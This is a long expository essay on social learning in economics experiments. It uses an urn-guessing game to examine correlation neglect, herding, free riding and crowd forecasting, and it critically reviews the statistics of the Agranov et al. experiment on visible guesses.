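Suppose the urn is red. In the first round nobody has seen a ball, so the guesses are random, and six of the eight happen to be green. The first eight balls are five red and three green. A player who counts only the balls will guess red, but one who adds the guesses to the balls finds seven reds and nine greens, and will guess green. If all eight players add the guesses, the second round puts eight more green guesses on the screen. If the next eight balls are again five red and three green, the balls favour red by 10 to 6, but the combined count favours green by 20 to 12.

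This group will never correct its mistake. Each round adds eight green guesses and at most eight red balls, so green's lead cannot shrink. A group that counts this way from the start, and breaks ties by tossing coins, will settle on the wrong urn about 31 percent of the time. Players who counted only the balls would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time by the last round.

Few people would give a guess as much weight as a ball, but a much smaller weight is enough to mislead a group. Eight balls favour the true colour by 1.6 on average (4.8 against 3.2), so eight wrong guesses cancel them out if each counts for a fifth of a ball. If each counts for more, the combined count of a unanimously wrong group will, on average, move further from the truth every round.

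How long a wrong herd lasts depends largely on whether players add up all the guesses so far or look only at the latest round. If they look only at the latest round, eight wrong guesses never count for more than eight balls, while the true colour's lead keeps growing. The herd breaks up once that lead reaches eight, which takes about five rounds on average.

A herd like this differs from the information cascade described earlier, which goes wrong because evidence stays hidden. Publishing everyone's signals would break up a mistaken cascade, but it can't help a group that already has the signals and misinterprets them.

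The two kinds of herd should also differ in how confident their members are. Someone who understands cascades is no surer after a hundred red guesses than after two, while someone who counts every copied guess as evidence grows more certain with each one.

### Correlation neglect

To avoid this mistake, people have to notice when several opinions share a source. Economists call the failure to allow for this *correlation neglect*. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested for it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* by giving two groups the same information in different forms.

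Participants at the University of Bonn estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for closer estimates. Four computers, A to D, each produced a figure that was right on average. One group saw all four figures. The other group saw A's figure and three messages, which averaged A's figure with B's, C's and D's respectively. This group could recover each missing figure by doubling the message and subtracting A's figure. The instructions explained how the messages were generated, and participants had to pass a quiz that included working out some messages before they could start.

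In one task the four figures were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw the messages 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88. Someone who averages those messages gives computer A five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter, because A's figure, 12, is included in all four. The median estimate was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

The two groups' estimates differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, each time in the direction that double counting would produce. Enke and Zimmermann also scored each person on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means averaging the messages as they stand. The median was 0.68 for people who saw the overlapping messages and 0.05 for those who saw the separate figures, with 47 people in each group. Most people scored near 0 or 1. The mistake cost those who saw the overlapping messages about €2.70 each,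 almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy. When the experimenters tripled the stakes, people took longer but made the same mistake.

Two variations suggest that people struggle more with noticing the overlap than with the arithmetic. The bias disappeared when there were only two computers and one averaged message, although this version was almost too easy because the message was itself the right answer. In the other variation, the same people saw separate figures in some tasks and overlapping messages in others, and the instructions told them to watch which was which. The average bias fell by nearly half, even though the sums were as hard as before.

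Unlike these participants, players in the urn game can see every ball, so they can ignore the guesses and don't need to reconstruct anything. But they have no diagram showing where each guess came from. If five players count separately, each with 73 percent reliability, and all guess green, their guesses multiply the odds that green leads by about 144. If four of them copy Ann, the factor is only 2.7.

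People sometimes give related information too little weight. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, gave participants ten forecasts of a company's earnings and told them how the forecasts were related. Participants gave too much weight to strongly and moderately correlated forecasts but too little to weakly correlated ones. They then saw the average of everyone's predictions, including their own. If the others were as accurate as they were, they would have done best to adopt the average, but they kept 19 to 26 percent of the weight on their own prediction.

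### Why copying several people is a mistake

Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, argue that a rational person should rarely copy several people at once. Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan draw balls privately from one of the two urns, and each announces red's lead over green based on everything he or she knows. Ann draws two red balls and announces a lead of two. Bob and Carol hear Ann but not each other. Bob draws one red ball and announces three. Carol draws one green ball and announces one. Dan hears all three.

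Dan should add Bob's and Carol's figures and then subtract Ann's, because both of them have already included her balls:

3 + 1 − 2 = 2.

This is red's true lead of two, from three red balls and one green. If Dan adds all three figures, he gets six. Eyster and Rabin call Dan's subtraction *anti-imitation*, meaning that if Ann favours red more strongly and the other figures stay the same, Dan should favour it less.

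They also point out that Ann's evidence works like public information, since everyone after her hears it. This links their argument to the urn game with public signals. Suppose Ann's two red balls are in plain view and Bob and Carol draw nothing. Both announce a lead of two, and Dan's sum is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, so the announcements add nothing to what he could already see. If he instead adds all three figures, he will think the red urn is 92 percent likely when the balls support only 69 percent.

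The right inference can look strange. In another of their examples, three people act in each round, each with private evidence, and see everyone from earlier rounds but not each other. All three people in each of the first two rounds are 60 percent confident of some claim. An observer with no evidence of her own should then be only about 23 percent confident of it. (The draft has 25 percent, but its formula gives 23.) After seeing three people at 60 percent, someone in the second round should have been at 77 percent without any private evidence. Since all three were only at 60, each must have had private evidence against the claim, and their combined evidence outweighs the first round's.

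Eyster and Rabin also prove that neglecting this can lead a whole society to become completely confident of something false, even as new private evidence keeps arriving. There is some chance of this if everyone counts their recent predecessors as more than one independent piece of evidence and nobody subtracts to correct for the overlap. The published version, *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful* (2014), states that a rational person imitates, on net, at most one person among those whose information is connected.

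The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is in general. It also assumes that everyone makes the mistake. In the urn game, one person who counts the evidence properly can protect herself, though she may do little to help a crowd that ignores her.

### The adding-up experiment

Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, tested whether people subtract when they should. They replaced probabilities with addition, so that anyone who understood the logic could find the answer. The 168 participants, students at University College London, received private numbers, each the difference between heads and tails in 100 simulated coin flips. Participants had to enter the sum of their own number and all the numbers earlier participants had received. They could see the earlier entries but not the numbers behind them. An entry earned £24, less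 25p for every unit of error.

In the first version, people moved one at a time. The latest entry should already include all the earlier participants' numbers, so a participant only has to add her own. About 75 percent did so. Most of the rest made mistakes, often by counting earlier entries more than once, but seeing the entries still helped. Participants earned £18.25 on average, compared with the £16.99 they would have earned by entering only their own numbers.

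In the second version four people moved in each period, without seeing each other's current entries. The first four enter their own numbers, and each person in the second period adds those four entries to her own number. Simple addition stops working in the third period, because all four second-period entries contain all four first-period numbers, so their sum counts each first-period number four times. Participants should add the second-period entries and subtract three times the sum of the first-period ones. They subtracted as required by the theory about 35 percent of the time in the third period, and only 16 percent over all the periods in which they should have.

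The errors then compounded. In one game, the earlier numbers summed to −12 by the last period. The four people who moved in that period entered −34, −1,654, −1,732 and −2,046. The person who entered −2,046 had subtracted exactly as the theory requires, assuming that everyone before had done the same. In most games, final entries were more than ten times as far from zero as they should have been. Participants earned £14.93 on average and would have earned £18.32 by ignoring everyone else.

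Eyster and colleagues believe theirs was the first experiment in which people did worse on average because they could see others' choices. But the signals were private. If everyone's coin-flip numbers had been on the screen, participants could have added them up and ignored the entries. So this is strong evidence that people fail to subtract what others' choices have in common, but much weaker evidence that visible choices hurt people who can see all the signals. The losses were also large partly because an entry can be any size, so one person's exaggeration increased the next person's, whereas a player in the urn game can only guess red or green.

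In *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence* (2018), Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues found the opposite tendency. Their participants took turns stating the probability that an item was valuable, after seeing a private signal and the probabilities that earlier people had stated. Early signals did not have the extra influence on later answers that double counting would have given them. Participants gave all their predecessors' signals about equal weight, but less than Bayes' rule recommends. When one person saw all the signals directly, the weights were close to correct. Angrisani and colleagues suspect that people doubted whether their predecessors had read their signals properly. They also suggest that the addition task was simple enough for participants to trust each other more. A player with similar doubts in the urn game would be hard to mislead but would gain little from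 a second opinion.

### Information overload

Visible guesses could also do harm, even if nobody copies them, by making the balls harder to read. By the last round there are 152 balls on the screen, and the other seven players' guesses add 133 more entries. Agranov and colleagues describe players who see both as having "twice as many pieces of information", and cite two earlier works on overload as reasons to expect worse decisions.

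Both works concern the number of options, which never changes in the urn game. In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin asked people to pick the largest of many amounts of money, each written out in words as an arithmetic problem. People missed the largest amount more often when there were more options or the arithmetic was longer. They tended to check the options one by one and stop at one that seemed good enough.

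*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) weakens the case for overload even when the number of options does grow. It combined the results of 50 experiments on whether people cope worse with larger choices and found an average effect close to zero, though results varied a lot between experiments. Having more options can be a burden in some conditions, but the pooled evidence gives no reason to expect that by default.

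One of Enke and Zimmermann's tests comes closer to the urn game. They took the easy version of their task, with two computers and two messages, and added two more messages that repeated or recombined the same two figures. Participants needed no extra arithmetic, because one of the messages was still the right answer. The average bias nevertheless rose by about 0.34 on the scale from 0 to 1, almost as much as the 0.38 gap in the main experiment. The number of redundant messages alone can therefore make judgments worse.

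The extra messages in that test looked exactly like evidence, so participants had to work out which ones to discount. In the urn game, the table clearly separates the guesses from the balls. A player who finds the guesses distracting can look only at the balls, though she may have trouble ignoring a column in which everyone has picked the other colour.

### When choices decide which evidence arrives

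In the urn game, eight new balls arrive every round whatever anyone guesses, so even a group that has settled on the wrong urn keeps receiving evidence against it. Groups that learn only about the options they try do not have this protection.

Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, studied such a case with 2,000 online participants, who played hiring managers in groups of ten. In each of 50 rounds, every manager hired a worker from one of ten groups, marked only by colour, and learned whether the hire had succeeded. Each success paid one cent. Some managers saw only their own results, and others saw the results of all ten managers in their group.

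According to the main text, the second set of managers saw everyone's choices and outcomes, but the supplement shows that they saw less. Under each colour, the screen showed running totals of successes and failures pooled across the ten managers, but not who had hired whom. A manager could add the two totals to see how often the group had hired a colour, or watch which totals rose after each round, and some participants did write about following the others. But the totals were mainly evidence about the workers, which managers in the other condition did not have. Gao and Bai therefore compared people who had a little evidence with people who had a lot, and did not add visible choices to evidence that everyone already shared.

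When one colour was better, managers who saw the pooled totals earned about 17 percent more. When all ten colours were equally good, the totals did not raise earnings, but they concentrated hiring. In over 78 percent of trials, a single colour received more than half of the hires in the last round. Simulated managers that learned by Bayes' rule also concentrated hiring when they shared results, though less than people did, so the effect does not depend on misreading the evidence. A later version, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, adds a sample of hiring professionals, who showed the same pattern.

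The cause is early luck. Suppose that blue and orange workers are equally good, but the first two blue hires fail. If managers learn alone, only those who made these hires will avoid blue, and the others will keep trying it. If they pool their results, all ten see the two failures and avoid blue, so nobody collects the evidence that would show the failures were bad luck. Blue workers then lose their chance of being hired, though the managers lose nothing because the other colours are just as good.

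Gao and Bai also asked participants at the end to divide 100 imaginary positions among the colours. In the equal condition, 20 percent of those who had seen pooled results gave all 100 to one colour, compared with 31 percent of those who had learned alone. The pooled group's answers were slightly more concentrated on average, but people who learned alone also came to believe in differences that didn't exist. The pooled totals may have mattered mostly because they led all ten managers to believe in the same difference.

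## The worry that people stop doing their own work

A player who counts other people's guesses as evidence is still trying to weigh the evidence, but another player might pick the most common colour among the seven guesses without looking at the balls. Economists call this *free riding*, which means saving one's own effort by relying on the work of others. Unlike the errors described so far, free riding may not be a mistake, because copying is quicker and less tedious than counting the balls. However, the other seven players may also have copied instead of counting.

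### A game of reading and copying

Suppose eight players look at the same table of balls, and each earns a prize *B* for naming the leading colour. The time and boredom of reading the table reduce a player's payoff by *c*. A player who reads it finds the leading colour with probability *q*, and a player who doesn't can only guess at random. After all eight have guessed, each player sees the guess of one other player, picked at random, and may switch to it.

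Let *r* be the probability that any given player reads. The guess a player sees is never more reliable than her own reading, so a reader has no reason to switch. A copier has a chance *r* of seeing a reader's guess, and otherwise sees a coin toss. On average, then,

reading earns *Bq* − *c*,

copying earns *B*[*rq* + (1 − *r*)/2].

If everyone reads, a copier is right as often as a reader and saves the cost, so copying pays better. If nobody reads, a copier does no better than a coin toss, and reading pays better as long as *c* is less than *B*(*q* − ½). Somewhere in between the two pay the same. Setting them equal gives the share of players who copy:

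1 − *r* = *c* ÷ [*B*(*q* − ½)].

With a prize of $1, a reading cost of 10 cents and readers who are right 73 percent of the time, the share of people who copy settles at 0.10 ÷ 0.23, or about 43 percent. People can reach this share without calculating it. If more than 43 percent copy, some copiers will notice that readers earn more and go back to reading, and if fewer copy, some readers will start copying.

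At this mix every player earns 63 cents on average, the same as if the guesses were hidden and everyone read. This is because copiers earn the same as readers, and readers earn the same whether or not anyone copies them. Accuracy falls to about 69 percent on average, because readers are still right 73 percent of the time but copiers are right only 63 percent of the time. The group wins fewer prizes, but this loss is equal in value to the effort it saves.

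Players have more to gain when they see all seven other guesses instead of one. If all eight read the table and then followed the majority, each would be right 91 percent of the time and earn 81 cents after costs. But a player who skipped the reading and followed the other seven would also be right 91 percent of the time, because an eighth equally reliable reading can only create ties. She would earn 91 cents. Every player has this incentive to skip the reading, and the majority becomes less reliable as more of them do. If the readers combine their own count with the seven guesses by Bayes' rule, reading and skipping pay the same when only about 28 percent of players read. Each player then earns 64 cents, one cent more than with hidden guesses, and the group's average accuracy drops to about 67 percent.

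Since everyone can see all the balls, a copier withholds no evidence from the group. The group loses only her reading of it.

### The same balance in evolution and in markets

Anthropologists know a version of this result as Rogers's paradox. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagined a species, the "snerdwump", whose environment has two possible states, each suited to a different behaviour. In every generation, the environment is disturbed with probability *u*, after which both states are equally likely. Some snerdwumps find out the current state for themselves, which uses up a fraction *c* of the benefit of behaving correctly. Others copy a random member of the previous generation, which uses up none of it.

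A copier may have copied a copier, who copied another, but every chain goes back to an animal that found out for itself. The longer the chain, the more chances the environment has had to change. If *p* is the share of copiers, adding up all the possible chains gives copying an average benefit, as a fraction of the full benefit, of

(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) ÷ [1 − *p*(1 − *u*)].

If a disturbance occurs in one generation out of five and learning uses up half the benefit, a lone copier gets 80 percent of the benefit, while an animal that learns for itself gets 50. Copiers therefore have more offspring and become more common. As they do, their share of the benefit falls, reaching 50 percent when three quarters of the species copy. The species is then no better off than before any of its members could copy. Rogers concluded that natural selection can favour copying without making a population better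 adapted.

*Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* presents a game-theoretic model in which copying also helps when there are few copiers, but its benefit falls towards zero as their number grows.

Copying does less harm in the urn game in one respect, because the urn never changes. An old guess stays useful, though less accurate than one based on all the evidence. If all eight players stopped reading after the second round and copied each other from then on, their guesses would rest on only the first eight balls. Even if they had read those balls perfectly, they would be right about 71 percent of the time in the last round, when a careful reader would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

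Rogers did not think that human culture is useless, and listed features missing from the model that might explain why it is useful. For example, snerdwumps never prefer to copy successful animals, never improve on what they copied, and don't choose between copying and learning according to how good their information is. *Critical Social Learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) offered a solution that allows for errors in both kinds of learning. A player in the urn game can use such a strategy too, by looking at the guesses first, accepting them if they are unanimous, and counting the balls only if they are split. This saves most of the effort, but it still depends on somebody else having counted.

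Grossman and Stiglitz reached a similar result about markets earlier, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). In their model, traders can either pay to learn something about an asset's return or look only at its price. Informed traders bid the price up when they expect a high return, so traders who paid nothing can infer some of that information from the price. As more traders pay, the price becomes more informative and the advantage of paying shrinks. In equilibrium, the two groups must do equally well after costs.

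Grossman and Stiglitz argued that a market with costly information cannot have perfectly informative prices. If prices revealed everything, nobody would pay for information. But then prices would contain no information, and somebody would gain by paying for it. Prices therefore have to stay noisy enough for informed traders to earn back what they spent.

They also found that when there is more noise, more traders buy information, and in their main example the increase is just large enough to keep the price as informative as before. Something similar happens in the reading game. Copiers are right about 63 or 64 percent of the time whether they see one guess or seven, because fewer people read when copying works better. The parallel is limited because informed traders profit partly at the expense of uninformed ones, while a reader in the urn game loses nothing when somebody copies her.

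### When too many people copy

In the reading game, copying at worst leaves people no better off. A group that keeps revising its guesses can do much worse, because it may settle on the wrong answer. In *Dynamical system model predicts when social learners impair collective performance*, Yang, Galesic and colleagues (2021) modelled a large group choosing between two options. A fixed share of people copy, responding to how popular each option currently is. The rest judge for themselves and favour the better option more often than not.

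The outcome depends on how strongly copiers react near an even split. Let *f*(*x*) be the rate at which copiers move to an option that a share *x* of the group favours, and let *f*′(½) be the slope of *f* at an even split. If the slope is greater than one, copiers overreact to small majorities. Yang and colleagues show that for two equally good options the critical share of copiers is then

1 ÷ *f*′(½).

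Above a critical share of copiers, the group has two stable states, one with a majority for each option, and which one it reaches depends on its starting point and chance. The critical share is higher when one option is better than when both are equally good. The majority always ends up choosing the better option if the share of copiers is below the critical level, but may settle on the worse one if it is above. If copiers choose each option in proportion to its popularity, or respond to popularity more weakly than that, there is no critical share and the majority always ends up choosing the better option.

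How people copy therefore matters as much as how many do. Adopting the guess of one random person gives a slope of exactly one, so a group of people who copy this way has no threshold. If copiers instead follow the majority of seven random people, the slope is about 2.2, which puts the threshold at 46 percent for equally good options. When those who read are right 73 percent of the time, solving the equations for these majority-followers gives a threshold of about 71 percent. With 75 percent copying, the group can get stuck with only about a fifth of its members naming the leading colour, although every reader is as reliable as before.

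In the reading game with seven visible guesses, about 72 percent of players copied, right at this threshold. The comparison is rough, because that game has eight players who each revise once, while Yang and colleagues describe a large crowd that revises continually. The urn game also becomes safer as it goes on, because the leading colour usually pulls further ahead and becomes easier to read. If readers are right 95 percent of the time, the threshold rises to about 79 percent.

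*Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution of learning* (2023) proves that, if copiers treat the two options alike, only the players' average tendency to judge alone affects where the group ends up. The group ends up in the same place whether a quarter of the players always judge alone or every player does so a quarter of the time.

Yang and colleagues also found that when the worse option gradually becomes the better one, a group with many copiers may stay with its old choice for a long time and then switch suddenly. A group in the urn game could likewise keep guessing red for several rounds after green has taken the lead.

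### What higher stakes do

Paying people more for being right is a possible remedy, based on the formula for the reading game. With a larger prize, the cost of reading matters less and fewer people copy. The table compares prizes of $1 and $3, with reading still costing 10 cents.

| Prize | Guesses a player sees | Players who read | Average accuracy | Average earnings after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
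| $1 | None | 100% | 73% | $0.63 |
| $1 | One | 57% | 69% | $0.63 |
| $1 | Seven | 28% | 67% | $0.64 |
| $3 | None | 100% | 73% | $2.09 |
| $3 | One | 86% | 73% | $2.09 |
| $3 | Seven | 65% | 82% | $2.40 |

Seeing one other person's guess does not raise earnings at any prize level. Seeing seven guesses barely helps when the prize is $1, but at $3 it raises earnings by about 15 percent and accuracy by nine points. Enough people still read the evidence themselves to make the majority's guess useful, and those who read it also consult the majority.

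Bloomfield and Hales (2009) found the same pattern in a financial forecasting experiment, reported in *An Experimental Investigation of the Positive and Negative Effects of Mutual Observation*. Analysts could revise their forecasts after seeing the consensus, which is the group's average forecast. They pooled their information, which should have improved their forecasts, but they also free rode, and this cancelled the gain unless they had strong incentives to be accurate.

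In a second experiment, participants played investors who used the analysts' forecasts. The investors anticipated both effects and adjusted their own forecasts for them, so people who know that a consensus may rest on little work can allow for it.

These analysts had more to gain from each other than players in the urn game do, because they had information to pool. If free riding can wipe out that larger benefit, it could presumably wipe out the smaller one of having mistakes corrected. Players in the urn game also had little incentive to do their own work, since counting the first eight balls properly was worth only about a cent and a half. Yet Agranov and colleagues found that visible guesses made players more accurate, so the benefit of seeing them outweighed any free riding.

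Incentives also affect who does the work. Tchernichovski, Jacoby and Conley (2023) ran large online experiments in which people could contribute ratings or leave that to others. When better incentives persuaded free riders to contribute, their ratings were better than the volunteers', and the group's judgment improved. People who leave the work to others may therefore be good at it. If the same is true in the urn game, the group loses some of its better counters when they copy.

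### Better forecasters and a worse average

So far the measure of success has been how often each person is right. Someone who wants a single answer from the whole group, such as an investor who reads the consensus forecast, cares instead about the accuracy of the average. Individual accuracy and the accuracy of the average can move in opposite directions.

In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) studied Estimize.com, a website where anyone can forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share. About a third of the forecasters were financial professionals, and many of the others were students or worked in other industries. Before forecasting, a user could open a page that showed the company's past earnings, the current consensus and everyone else's forecasts. The site logged who had looked at the page, so Da and Huang could compare forecasts made with and without it. Their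 data covered about 38,000 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements.

For the same announcement, users who had looked at the page were closer to the truth by about 0.7 cents a share. The gap shrank to about 0.3 cents when Da and Huang compared forecasts by the same person. But the consensus got worse as more people looked. They estimated that the consensus was 3.8 cents less accurate when every user had looked than when none had, a large difference when the median error was three cents. When they averaged the forecasts of the two groups separately for each announcement, the average from users who hadn't looked was closer to the truth 59 percent of the time.

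Seeing someone else's forecast can make one person more accurate but the group's average less accurate. Suppose a company earns 100 cents a share. Ann forecasts 90 and Bob, working alone, forecasts 114. They are off by 10 and 14 cents, but their average, 102, is off by only 2. Now suppose Bob sees Ann's forecast and moves halfway towards it, to 102. He is now off by 2 cents instead of 14, but their average is 96, which is off by 4. The average got worse because Bob's overestimate had offset Ann's underestimate, and it is now too small to do so.

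Da and Huang make this exact with an identity that holds for any set of forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. When Bob works alone, this is 148 − 144 = 4. When he looks at Ann's forecast, it is 52 − 36 = 16. Looking reduced the individual errors, but it reduced the diversity by more. In the Estimize data, the forecasts made after looking had smaller individual errors for 54 percent of the announcements but were more diverse for only 41 percent.

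This can happen even when everyone reasons well. Da and Huang (2015), an earlier draft with the same title, contains a model in which forecasters speak in turn and each combines her own private signal with the consensus so far. If they all weight the two correctly, each forecast equals the average of every signal up to that point, and the last forecast is as good as the group could make it. The consensus is still worse than the last forecast because it includes all the earlier ones in the average. The first person's signal is part of every forecast, so it gets too much weight. With two forecasters, it gets three quarters of the weight instead of half.

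Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, describes the same difficulty for information that all forecasters share from the start. Every forecaster uses it, so the average gives it too much weight. Peker proposes paying experts according to how accurate the crowd's average is, which gives them a reason to correct for this in their own forecasts.

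People who looked at the page may have differed from those who did not, perhaps because they knew less about the company. Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. The site hid other users' forecasts for that quarter from randomly chosen users, who could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang paired each of these blind forecasts with one that another user had made at about the same time with the page visible. The blind forecasts were slightly less accurate individually, but their average was more accurate for 62 of the 103 announcements. The paper puts the chance of such a result below 1 in 10,000 if the two methods are equally good. A simple coin-toss test puts it at about 1 in 40, which is much weaker evidence but still fairly good.

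The blind users could revise their forecasts once the site had restored the page. In a pilot covering 13 companies, the average of the blind forecasts beat the average of the revised ones ten times, lost twice and tied once. This convinced Estimize to hide other people's forecasts from everyone at first, starting in November 2015. But the ten wins, including one of a hundredth of a cent for Apple, add up to about 3.2 cents a share. The two losses add up to about the same amount, nearly all of it from one company.

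The results after the switch are more persuasive. For the same 1,641 companies, the Estimize consensus beat the Wall Street consensus 57 percent of the time before the experiment and 64 percent of the time in the year after the switch. Other things on the site may have changed too, although Da and Huang checked that the improvement did not come simply from having more forecasters.

This is indirect evidence about the urn game, because Estimize users had private information. Some may have been employees or customers of the companies they were forecasting. When such a user moves towards the consensus, the average loses facts that nobody else had. The eight urn players all see the same balls, so they have no such facts to lose, but their mistakes can become less independent. The identity above applies to mistakes in reading the evidence as well as to differences in information.

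Da and Huang did not observe free riding itself either. They measured how much weight users gave their own information, not how hard they worked. On average, users gave their own information too much weight even after looking at the page, though they did so less than users who had not looked. Participants in another forecasting experiment, *Did You See What I Saw?*, also reacted too little to each other's forecasts. People can evidently give others' opinions too little weight and still make the group's average worse by looking at them.

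A player in the urn game wins the $20 based only on her own guess, so a loss of diversity in the group doesn't reduce her chance of winning that round. An outsider who wanted the group's best single answer would do better to collect the eight guesses before showing them to anyone.

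## The experiment that added visible choices to shared signals

Agranov and colleagues tested these competing views on 234 undergraduates, 82 in the signals-only treatment and 152 in the signals-and-actions treatment. They published the study in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2026, four years after they first circulated it.

### How the sessions ran

Each participant attended one session of about 90 minutes and played the two-urn game ten times. The computer reshuffled the groups of eight after every game. (Because 82 is not a multiple of eight, at least one signals-only group can't have had exactly eight of these participants.) In the signals-and-actions treatment, the on-screen table showed everyone's balls as circles and everyone's guesses as rectangles.

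A correct guess in the paid round earned $15 more than a wrong one, so each extra percentage point of accuracy in that round was worth 15 cents. After the main game, participants solved six reasoning puzzles, made two small investment choices that measured their willingness to take risks, estimated how well they had done on the puzzles, and described their strategies.

The Bayesian benchmark rises from 71 percent in round 2 to over 99 percent in round 20, averaging about 93 percent over those rounds. In round 1, before any balls were drawn, players in both treatments did no better than a coin toss.

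### Accuracy and agreement

Players who saw only the balls guessed the urn correctly about 78 percent of the time, compared with about 83 percent for players who also saw each other's guesses. Agranov and colleagues estimate the gap at 5.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.8. The gap hardly changed during a game, at 4.7 points in rounds 2 to 10 and 5.4 in rounds 11 to 20. It was worth about 75 cents to the average player.

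Both groups fell well short of 93 percent, and visible guesses closed about a third of the shortfall. Much of the signals-only group's shortfall probably comes from the quarter of its participants who barely responded to the balls. If they guessed at random and everyone else was right 88 percent of the time, the group's average would be about 78 percent, which is what Agranov and colleagues observed. Random guessing would account for about 11 of the group's 15 missing percentage points.

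Visible guesses raised agreement more than accuracy. Agranov and colleagues measured agreement by the share of a group that makes the more popular guess, which runs from 50 percent in an even split to 100 percent when everyone agrees. (Eight people tossing coins would average 64 percent.) Agreement was 9.5 points higher when players could see each other's guesses. If each player had become 5 points more accurate, with errors as independent as before, agreement would have risen by only about 5 points. The extra agreement suggests that players copied one another's guesses, including wrong ones.

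The majority's guess also improved. In groups with a strict majority, that majority was right more than 90 percent of the time in both treatments, and 3.8 percentage points more often when guesses were visible. The advantage was about 5 points in the first half of the game and 2.5 in the second. In the signals-only treatment, where players never saw each other's guesses, the majority beat its average member by more than ten points, so the players' mistakes must have been independent enough for a majority vote to cancel many of them.

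Da and Huang found the reverse at Estimize. This may be because forecasters there had private information that was lost when they copied others, and because an average, unlike a majority vote, depends on how far off each wrong answer is.

### Close tallies

Agranov and colleagues sorted the tallies into five bands according to how far one colour was ahead. About half fell in the middle band, the weak signals. These signals are weak mainly because the lead is hard to see. A lead of fourteen, the largest in this band, gives an error-free player odds of 1.5¹⁴, or about 292 to 1.

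Most mistakes happened in this band. Players who saw only the balls chose the leading colour 73 percent of the time, and players who also saw guesses did so 79 percent of the time.

Agranov and colleagues tested whether players were following each other by estimating, separately for each band, how a player's chance of guessing red varied with the share of the other seven who had guessed red in the previous round. The others' guesses made a large difference when signals were weak and almost none when one colour was far ahead. Agranov and colleagues conclude that players sensibly rely on each other's guesses when the balls don't clearly favour one colour.

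This analysis probably exaggerates the difference. Suppose Ann counts perfectly and never looks at anyone's guess. The weak band includes tallies where red leads by twelve and tallies where green leads by twelve. In both cases Ann guesses the leading colour, and so do most of the others, so she appears to follow them closely although she ignores them. In the strong bands the same colour always leads, so her guess never changes and she appears to ignore the others.

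A second analysis avoids most of this problem by holding constant the exact odds implied by the balls. At the median odds, a player in the signals-and-actions treatment was over 10 percentage points more likely to be right if all the others had been right in the previous round than if none had, so players do seem to copy one another. Agranov and colleagues also accounted for the exact tally in the model they fit to the whole experiment, and found that others' guesses matter.

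### Who gained from the guesses

The six puzzles, three about patterns and three about rotating cubes, served as a rough IQ test. Agranov and colleagues called participants high-IQ if they solved at least four and low-IQ otherwise. Their estimates imply the following success rates:

| | Balls only | Balls and guesses |
|---|---|---|
| High-IQ players | 82% | 86% |
| Low-IQ players | 75% | 79% |

Agranov and colleagues write that high-IQ players do well with or without social information, while low-IQ players do badly without it. But the results don't show that low-IQ players gain more from seeing guesses. The estimated gain is 4.7 points for high-IQ players and 3.7 for low-IQ players, and both figures are very imprecise.

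They also ranked participants by how often they were right and compared the two treatments at each point in the ranking. The gap was largest at the 5th, 10th and 25th percentiles, and was about 5 points at higher percentiles. This may be because people who don't count the signals can still copy others' choices, but it could also be because the signals-only sessions happened to draw more people who weren't trying.

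Agranov and colleagues then estimated how strongly each player in the signals-and-actions treatment responded to others' guesses when signals were weak, and split each IQ group at its median response. Among low-IQ players, those who responded more were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for those who responded less. Among high-IQ players, the figures were 91 and 81 percent. They conclude that relying on others' guesses improves performance for everyone.

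These differences are large, but they are correlations, because nobody assigned players to rely on others more or less. The estimate of how strongly a player responds to others is also a problem, because it uses the same broad band of weak signals as before. It will count Ann, who only looks at the balls, as responding strongly, and a player who guesses at random as barely responding. Good counters would therefore look like heavy users of other people's guesses even if they never used them, and these apparent heavy users would do better.

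The IQ results give some support to this explanation. By the same measure, high-IQ players relied on others' guesses more than low-IQ players. Yet when asked after the game, the two groups described the guesses as useful about equally often, and more than two thirds of those who called them redundant were high-IQ. One participant wrote that the other players didn't know the answer either, and another pointed out that they were all guessing from the same information.

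### Three sessions against eight

The 5-point gap is significant only at the 10 percent level, even though it rests on 44,460 guesses. Guesses by the same person are related, and so are guesses by people in the same session. *Session-effects in the laboratory* (Frechette, 2012) discusses how participants in one session may resemble each other more than participants in different sessions. In this experiment, people in the same session play with one another repeatedly, and in the signals-and-actions treatment they can pick up each other's mistakes. Agranov and colleagues therefore *clustered* their standard errors by session, which allows any two guesses in the same session to be related. The comparison is then, in effect, between three signals-only sessions and eight others.

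Economists disagree about whether to cluster standard errors by session. According to *Clustering Standard Errors at the "Session" Level*, clustering does not remove the effects of anything peculiar to a session. A distracting chat window in one session, for example, would still lower the average for that session's treatment. Clustering by person or decision group can also give larger standard errors, according to the paper. But clustering by person is hard to justify in this experiment, because it would treat players as unrelated even though they watched each other's guesses.

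Clustering can also give seriously unreliable results when there are few clusters, because the standard theory assumes many, as MacKinnon (2026) warns in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) illustrate the problem in *Inference with few treated units* by simulating a treatment that has no effect. They compared 100 untreated units with a handful of treated ones, using a test that should falsely detect an effect 5 percent of the time. With three treated units, it did so 22 percent of the time.

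The signals-only sessions are the comparison group, but having very few control clusters is just as bad as having very few treated ones, according to *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for researchers.

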